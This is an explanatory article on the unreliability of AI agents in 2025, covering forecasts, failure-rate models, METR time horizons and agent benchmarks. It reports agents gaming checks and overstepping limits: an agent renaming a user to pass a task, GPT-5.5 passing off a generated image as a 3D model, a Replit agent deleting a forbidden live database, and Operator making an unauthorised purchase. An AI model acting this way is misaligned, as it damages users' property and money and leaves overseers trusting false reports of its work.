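# Unreliable AI agents in 2025 as evidence that current methods lack needed capabilities

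## The predictions that 2025 would be the year of agents

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and choosing each action based on the result of the last. In January 2025, executives at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, predicted that agents would begin to do useful real-world work that year, including some of the work employees do. By the autumn, many programmers were using agents daily, but the agents still failed at a good share of the tasks people gave them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, concluded in October 2025 that agents lacked several abilities an employee needs, and that closing the gap would take about a decade. Others saw the same failures as an early stage of a technology that was improving fast.

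### How an agent works

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text one small piece at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, gives the example of "Pleased to meet", which a model early in training will complete with "you". After training on roughly an internet's worth of text, the model has a vast store of knowledge and can write in the style of almost any author. Developers then train it further to follow instructions.

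The training stage that mattered most for agents is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. From late 2024 AI companies relied on a version of this in which a program does the scoring, by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. The software developer Simon Willison, in his review of the year (Willison (2025), in *2025*), quotes Karpathy's account that models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps, which looks to people like reasoning. Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to much longer runs of this training on models about as large as before. In the dispute over agents, "current methods" means the combination of large networks, pretraining, reinforcement learning, and more computing power for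 each.

A model only outputs text, so to act it needs a harness, the ordinary software that gives it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Suppose a programmer reports that an application crashes when a customer leaves the date field empty. The harness sends the model this report and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then outputs a change to the code and a request to run the tests. One test fails, the harness adds the error message to the input, and the model tries a different change. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the work is done, but the design doesn't guarantee that the message is true.

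An agent can therefore improve through either a better model or a better harness. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known agents for programming.

### Two meanings of "agent"

On 17 October 2025 Willison accepted in print that 2025 had been the year of agents. A day later he listened to Karpathy tell the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. In the note he wrote about it, Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, traced the contradiction to the word. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people across the board, though definitions differ.)

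Willison had settled on his own definition of an agent only that September, after avoiding the term for months because everybody seemed to mean something slightly different by it. He defined an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Karpathy had a much higher standard in mind, something like "an employee or an intern that you would hire". An intern remembers what you explained days earlier and can use whatever software the office runs on. A program that fixes a bug in ten minutes and retains nothing afterwards meets Willison's definition but falls far short of Karpathy's.

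Whether a prediction about agents comes true can depend on which definition of "agent" is used, and much of the disagreement over 2025 is between two groups who are each right under their own definition. Willison granted that human-replacement agents that keep learning on the job were not going to happen in 2025, but said that coding agents that run tools well were "here already". Karpathy called the existing coding agents pretty good at boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet.

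Willison began 2025 by predicting that agents were not going to happen. He thought nobody could solve what he calls the gullibility problem, the tendency of models to believe what they are told, and he regarded replacing human staff with language models as science fiction. In December he judged himself "half right" because the assistant that does anything you ask had not appeared, but agents for coding and search had turned out to be extraordinarily useful.

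### What the companies predicted

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the most famous of the predictions in *Reflections*, a blog post marking two years of ChatGPT. He wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a material difference to what companies produce (Altman, 2025). VentureBeat (2025) dated the post to 5 January.

Altman's wording was more careful than its reputation. He said "may" and "the first" agents, so a handful of working examples would fulfill the first half of the sentence. The second half, about companies' output, would require more, though he gave no threshold or way to measure it. The phrase "join the workforce" suggests he meant agents that work as employees, as does the preceding sentence, in which he said OpenAI was now confident that it knew how to build AGI. VentureBeat's reporter also read the passage that way, as a forecast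 that companies could soon augment or even replace staff. The reporter estimated that reactions were split about evenly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, was among the doubters and argued that simply enlarging language models might have reached diminishing returns.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, spoke at Davos on 21 January, and Axios turned his remarks into the slogan with its headline *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). Weil expected ChatGPT to go from a "super smart thing" that answers questions to "doing things in the real world for you". A year later, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport recalled in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Weil's examples were filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. This claim differs from Altman's, because a system that books a hotel room needs tools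 and a loop but would not be considered to have joined the workforce.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also belongs on the list, though his exact words are less certain. Blockchain.News (2025), an aggregator of technology news, reported that he proclaimed 2025 the year of agents in a post on 6 October. Three quarters of the year had passed by then, so the statement was closer to a verdict than a forecast. AI Engineer (2025) also published a talk from its conference for people who build AI software, in which the writer and podcaster known as Swyx named Brockman, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella as advocates of the year of agents. Swyx added that calling 2025 the year of agents did not make it so, and that forecasters often confuse what they want with what will happen. He and his co-host had been sceptics.

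Others made bolder predictions than Altman's, some with deadlines. Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, records one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked it false in the relevant sense when the six months ended in September, arguing that the number of lines is not the measure that matters. She also marked false a claim from an account on X that Manus, an agent from a start-up, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. She graded Marcus correct for forecasting that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his wager with the policy researcher Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. Most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated progress, but she warns that it is a convenience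 sample and that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking things.

Assessments of 2025 again depended on the definition people used. Newport's title presupposes that AI had not joined the workforce. OpenAI, in a review of the year for developers, described more teams delegating work to agents instead of prompting models step by step. Both accounts can be true, because a team can delegate many tasks to software that could not fill an employee's role.

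### A forecast of stumbling agents

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the forecast that most complicates the story. Its five authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, expected faster progress than almost anyone. They imagined AI systems automating AI research and surpassing human ability in every field by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

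*AI 2027* titles its entry for mid-2025 "Stumbling Agents". Companies advertise personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet, but few people use them. Meanwhile, coding and research agents begin to transform their professions out of public view. The agents are "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies find a use for them anyway. Even the imagined leading model of early 2026 is bad at simple but long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before, and *AI 2027* compares it to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". This part of the scenario was not especially controversial among people worried about AI. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a section-by-section commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),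 says only "Full agreement" about the mid-2025 entry.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, assessed its forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They judged the passage on unreliable agents broadly accurate, though they thought coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. They also judged the prediction about assistants correct. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, did struggle to find widespread use. This counts against Weil's prediction even on the looser meaning of "agent", because his own examples were errands of this kind.

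For the numerical forecasts, they calculated a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The overall pace was roughly 0.65, at which a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the two authors preferred to average over categories to keep compute from dominating the result.

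The scenario's largest miss was on a benchmark directly relevant to agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source software, and a system passes an item if its fix passes the project's tests. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. Survey respondents also overestimated progress, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81 percent. The length of coding task that models can finish 80 percent of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

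A self-assessment may be biased, and a phrase like "in practice unreliable" is easy to satisfy, but the numbers are specific and the published results include misses as well as hits. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside reader's review, found one measure running ahead of the scenario. In October 2025 a system's score on a test of computer use (operating ordinary software through screen, mouse and keyboard) passed the scenario's projection for August, and the reviewer called it essentially level with skilled people. Scores like this coexisted with assistants that few people wanted to use, which is a reason for caution about inferring reliability from benchmarks.

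The pace has since risen to about 0.75 as of July 2026, according to a preliminary analysis that Lifland and Kokotajlo added as a note to their grading. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That comparison is narrower than the overall grade and rests on an estimate for one company.

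The same people forecast both unreliable agents in mid-2025 and rapid progress afterwards to very capable ones. Someone who thought the whole approach was missing a crucial ingredient would also have expected this unreliability, so the agents' frequent failures do little to show which view is right.

### The argument from unreliable agents

Karpathy gave his view in a few sentences of conversation. Agents "just don't work", he told Patel; they lack intelligence, cannot handle enough kinds of input, cannot operate a computer properly and do not retain what you tell them, and "it will take about a decade to work through all of those issues". Laid out in order, the argument that he and others made runs:

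1. AI agents were unreliable in 2025.
2. The cause is a capability, or several, that current methods lack.
3. Supplying what is missing will take about ten years.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Whether agents were unreliable depends on which agents and tasks are considered, and on whether they are judged on repairing a bug or on doing a job for a month. The claim about the cause is the contentious one, because two versions of it are easily confused. The first is that the agents of 2025 lacked an ability, which describes particular products. The second is that current methods lack it, which means developers could not produce the ability however long they kept applying those methods. A list of the products' failings does not establish the second version. Karpathy's list mixes items that look like matters of degree, such as not enough intelligence, with items that look like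 absent functions, such as learning on the job. He presented the ten-year figure as a feeling about problems that he considered difficult but surmountable.

The rival explanation is that the same methods needed more training, better harnesses and time, and that nothing fundamental was missing. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, holds a strong version of this view (Sequoia Capital's interview with him is titled *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*). In a passage that Taylor quotes, he lists the fundamental concepts as language models built on transformers (the network design that nearly all of them use), the scaling up of pretraining, reasoning, and a growing range of inputs such as images, and he expects no new trends beyond these even in 2035. The history of coding agents gives this some support, because one big gain came from more of a known kind of training.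 By Willison's account, the big gain from reasoning models was in driving tools, because a model trained to reason can plan several steps, run them and revise the plan when a result is wrong.

McGrew's position does not imply a definite timeline. Someone who believes that all the ideas exist could still expect ten years of engineering, and someone who believes that an idea is missing could expect it to be found within a year. *AI 2027* is not a pure example of the rival explanation either. The model it describes for January 2027 improves mostly through near-constant reinforcement learning on a growing set of tasks, with developers updating the network every day, but the scenario also gives later systems a long-term memory, which sounds like one of the things Karpathy said was missing.

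The two explanations lead to different expectations. If current methods are enough, failures should become rarer on most kinds of work as training runs lengthen and harnesses improve. If a capability is missing, agents should get better at tasks that a program can check but keep failing wherever the work depends on that capability. It is hard to say what would count as supplying it. For example, a harness can have the model write notes to a file at the end of the day and load them the next morning. Someone who thinks current methods are enough will call that memory, built from parts that already existed in 2025. Someone on Karpathy's side can reply that notes are not enough, because an employee who had to relearn the job from her own notes every morning would not keep it for long.

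## Why agents failed at whole jobs in 2025

An agent can be good at every step of a job and still usually fail at the whole job. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. It then completes a job of n steps with probability p^n. At 99 percent per step, it completes a ten-step job about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred-step job only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the hundred-step job about 90 percent of the time. To complete 99 out of 100 hundred-step jobs correctly, it can make only about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

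By this arithmetic, the same agent can impress in a short demonstration and often fail at long work without lacking any particular ability. But two of its assumptions are wrong for real agents.

An agent that makes a mistake at one step in a hundred has about a 37 percent chance of finishing a hundred steps if every mistake is final. But agents can correct some mistakes. A coding agent, for example, runs the tests, gets an error message and tries again. If the agent catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its chance of finishing rises to about 90 percent, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes.

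The other assumption is that mistakes are independent. An agent that misreads the brief may get every step wrong in that attempt and none wrong in the next. If it gets every step wrong in one attempt out of a hundred and makes no mistakes in the rest, it is 99 percent reliable both per step and on the whole job. When mistakes cluster like this, the simple formula is too pessimistic. Early mistakes can also cause later ones, which makes skill at the later steps much less useful. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 recorded runs, found that success fell as tasks lengthened wherever the task was not trivial for the model. Every model's success fell most steeply on a task called cipher, in which one misapplied edit near the start invalidates everything after it. The structure of the task seemed to matter almost as much as the capability of the model.

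### A half-life for agents

The number of steps in a job depends on how finely one divides it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task by the time a skilled human would need for it, and assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each of those minutes. Under this assumption, the way a task is divided does not affect the chance of completing it, so an agent is as likely to complete a 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

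Write S(t) for the probability of completing a task of length t. The assumption says that S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t), and the only declining curves with this property are exponential ones. If H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

An agent's half-life, H, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

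Solving for t gives H × log2(1/q), the length of the longest task that an agent can complete with probability q. The right-hand column of the table lists these lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 whose half-success length METR estimated at 59 minutes.

| Success rate required | Longest task, as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
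| 50% | 1 | 59 minutes |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

METR estimated that the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks, which Ord considered close enough to his own figure given the noise in the data. Over METR's 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. If his model holds up to a 99 percent success rate, an agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would reach that rate only on tasks of under a minute.

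Ord tentatively concluded that agents fail at a constant rate because tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which under a constant failure rate implies about 6 percent at twelve hours, but they still completed more than 20 percent at that length. Perhaps people recover from their mistakes better. Ord also pointed out another possible explanation, that the human curve pools people of different ability, and a mixture of fast and slow exponential declines falls more slowly than a single one.

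A constant failure rate was the best guess for less than a year. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the success rate on tasks of length t is S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k), where H is the half-life. With k = 1 this is Ord's model, and with k below 1 the failure rate per minute falls as a task goes on. Hamilton got values of k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February 2026 that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. On the new curve, agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their half-life and worse on shorter ones. With k = 0.6 and a half-life of one hour, the longest task that an agent completes 99 percent of the time is about 3 seconds, compared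 with 52 seconds under the constant rate.

The Weibull curve's estimate of three seconds for tasks done with 99 percent reliability is hard to believe, and Ord did not endorse it. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a length twenty times as long. Ord concluded that task lengths at that level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

The falling failure rate could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, rather than from agents becoming more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of fifteen minutes. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the agent completes 45 percent of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then imply 20 percent at two hours, but the agent completes 36 percent, because almost all its successes at that length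 are on easy tasks. The pooled curve flattens even though the failure rate stays constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that no curve of the usual kinds, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

Repeated attempts at the same task partly show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao used them to re-analyse METR's data and found no good evidence that any model's failure rate fell as a task went on. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the rate appeared to rise, as it would if errors compound. But in the later release this rise vanishes for tasks whose human times come from timed attempts, and the finding depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. It could also mean only that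 difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time does. Whether the agents of 2025 recovered from their mistakes is therefore unsettled, and poor recovery is one of the more plausible candidates for a missing ability.

### The same task, several times

Most published scores are averages over tasks, which don't show whether an agent would succeed again at a task it has just completed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, proposed measuring this with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Researchers on code generation already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits programming, where tests can pick out a good attempt, but an agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt.

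Two agents can both score 50 percent when one always completes the same half of the tasks and the other completes every task half of the time. Their pass^1, or average score, is the same. Their pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all of four attempts, is 50 percent for the predictable agent and about 6 percent for the erratic one. An employer can give the predictable agent the tasks it does well and keep the rest, but somebody has to check everything the erratic one produces. *τ-bench*'s pass^k measure became common in work on agents, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it and also sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every attempt, on some attempts and on none.

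Real agents are between fully predictable and fully random, and on METR's tasks their results were more consistent across repeated runs than they would be if errors were independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60 percent if the runs were independent. He also cites an estimate by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that requiring four successes in a row shortens the task length at which agents succeed half the time by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and Ord's original model were right, the factor would be 4.

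Many of the failures clustered on particular tasks, which matters for the argument that agents lacked a capability. If an agent fails a task once in five tries, checking or retrying will fix most of those failures. An agent that fails the same task on every attempt lacks something the task requires. That could be a fact or a tool as easily as a general ability, and the failure alone does not show whether more training would supply it.

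### Office work in an invented company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a small simulated software company. The company has a code repository, an online office suite, a project tracker and a chat service, all filled with data, and agents can message colleagues played by a language model. The 175 tasks cover software engineering, project management, data science, administration, personnel and finance. Agents get partial credit for reaching checkpoints, most of which simple programs verify. About twenty people spent about 3,000 hours writing the tasks.

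Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3 percent of the tasks and scoring 39.3 percent with partial credit. It averaged 27 steps and about four dollars per task. If every step had been equally risky and every mistake final, that completion rate would imply about 96 percent success per step. But some steps were much harder than others. Tasks in the online office suite often opened with a welcome message that had to be closed, and an agent that read pages as text could not find the way to close it.

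Xu and colleagues describe other failures that would also be strange for an office worker. In one task the agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting her. In another it could not find the right person on the chat service, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name. The second failure is worse than an ordinary mistake because a checker who looked only for a message to someone with that name would have passed the agent's work.

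Agents did much better on software engineering than on administration and finance, which most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI developers had concentrated on coding, where public training data is plentiful and well-known benchmarks reward progress, while finance departments keep their paperwork private. If they are right, part of the weakness came from gaps in the training data, which supports the view that current methods would be enough with more and broader training. Missing data is a less convincing explanation for the agents' trouble with social understanding and complicated software, which were both among the most common obstacles.

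The test used tasks with clear goals that a program could check, so an actual job at the company would be harder. It did not measure how people perform on the same tasks, so nobody knows how far 30 percent is below a human employee's score.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to whole jobs. The researchers, mostly at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the client's brief and input files. The 240 projects cover 23 categories, including product design, architecture, animation, audio, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional eleven and a half hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than a hundred hours.

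Agents received the brief and the files for each project. Three evaluators then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. The majority decided, and the evaluators agreed with each other about 94 percent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judged the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

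Manus had the best rate in October 2025, at 2.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 reached 2.1 percent, GPT-5 1.7 percent and the ChatGPT agent 1.3 percent. Manus completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments and found that 46 percent of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete, 18 percent had corrupted files and 15 percent contradicted themselves (a deliverable could have more than one problem). Agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and 3D views of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Most of their successes were in work that a model can do in text or with an image or sound generator, such as logos, sound effects for a retro game, reports and interactive charts.

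A person would notice many of these faults on opening the file. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a moving image or operating a 3D program. The agents therefore largely lacked the repair step described in the arithmetic above.

By July 2026 the best rate had risen about sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier given 16.1 percent for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Counting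 every missing project as a failure would have made it 14.6 percent, still well ahead of the other models.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from better models, because the harness changed too. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than thirty professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic has no more objections or the budget runs out. The Center found the critic especially useful because agents tend to judge their own output too kindly, but it published no comparison with and without the critic. However much the critic contributed to the rise, it did some of the checking that had been missing, using existing kinds of models.

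For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a malformed shape without textures. The Center's automated judge, which had been tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. Catching the fake would have required opening and inspecting the 3D file, and operating such software is among the things agents still do worst.

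Another result on the same page does not fit well with the compounding account of failure. On these projects, agents' success stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. Agents finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Errors could still compound within each kind of project if human hours are a poor guide to the number of steps an agent has to take, but compounding cannot explain why some short jobs were out of reach. For the mixed work that freelancers do, the type of job seems to have mattered more than its length, which gives some support to the people who said agents lacked needed abilities.

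Even a very high score would leave much of employment untested, because the index excludes work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged the index's tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that whole digital professions could be automated.

### Failures that cannot be undone

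A benchmark restarts from a clean copy after each failure, but an agent's failures on real jobs can cause real harm. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a running application's live database, which its instructions had forbidden. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this case alongside an unauthorised purchase by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which had skipped the step where the user confirms.

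In an average success rate, a deleted database and a badly formatted table each count as one failure. Prompt instructions are a weak safeguard because they only make an action less likely, and an agent that takes thousands of actions will sooner or later take unlikely ones. A harness can prevent deletion by withholding permission to delete. Some of the damage that agents did in 2025 was therefore avoidable without a better model, though avoiding it would have meant giving agents less freedom than a trusted employee has.

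### Did reliability improve more slowly than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, measured reliability separately from the average score. They divided it into four parts, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering: consistency (whether repeated attempts give the same result), robustness (whether the result stays the same when the wording or tools change slightly), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them, and they used the 165 tasks in its validation set. From *τ-bench* they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

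Every agent attempted each task five times. The Princeton group also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, renamed fields in the data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware.

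Over 24 months of model releases, a combined measure of reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They coped well with failing tools but could still have trouble with a reworded request. On GAIA they were no better than older models at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. Consistency stayed low throughout, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so.

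The headline finding depends partly on the formula for consistency. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures out of five also score 1, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why small models did well, and it means that users can still benefit from newer agents when consistency stays flat. If C is the average consistency and A the average success rate, the chance of succeeding twice in a row at the same task is A − (1 − C)/4. If C stays at 0.6 while A rises from 40 to 70 percent, that chance doubles from 30 to 60 percent.

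Their finding is best read narrowly. Agents came to succeed at more tasks, but the range of tasks they complete only some of the time did not shrink much. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, that they used a single harness for each, and that the metrics could be combined in other ways. They deliberately left safety out of the combined score so that averaging would not hide a rare catastrophe.

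Unpredictable failures matter less when a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their unreliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a good assistant if someone reviews its work, but without a reviewer, a tenth of its tasks go wrong and nobody knows in advance which ones.

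## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

A score such as 30 percent on a set of office tasks depends on which tasks the researchers wrote, and it stops rising once models can do nearly all of them. METR proposed the 50% time horizon, a measure that can be compared across sets of tasks. Like Ord's half-life, it is the length of task that a model completes half the time, but it doesn't assume a constant failure rate. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It kept rising through 2025, even though agents disappointed many people who tried to give them whole jobs.

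### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks that a program can score. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

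METR then hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them. For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings. The timings covered more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

Each agent attempted every task about eight times. Where a task gave partial credit, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark based on human performance, so that every run counted as a success or a failure. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

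p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need for a task, and p(t) is the model's estimated chance of completing it. The fit finds the two numbers h and β for each model. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), and if β is smaller, the odds fall less. Rearranging the formula gives the length of task that a model completes with any chosen probability p:

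horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's h against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fitted a straight line. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The line implied a doubling every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Release dates are used only in this last step, so the method does not build in exponential growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) criticised other parts of the analysis but accepted the exponential trend.

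The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and agents usually finish much faster. Here too, failures cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes new estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

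### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of 27 minutes to 289 is 0.093, which the formula sets equal to (1/4)^(1/β). This makes β about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third.

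The table extends the curve to higher success rates and compares it with the constant failure rate of Ord's original model.

| Success rate | METR's curve, β = 0.58 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

The seven-second figure is an extrapolation that the data cannot support. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, explained in a later post for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in every length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of set-up mistakes, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

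Even the 27 minutes is doubtful, because two numbers, h and β, describe the whole curve. A model that does better on very long tasks can therefore end up with a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that agents became more capable without becoming more dependable. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. On these numbers, the task length that the best model completes half the time more than doubled between August and November, while the length it completes 80% of the time rose by two minutes.

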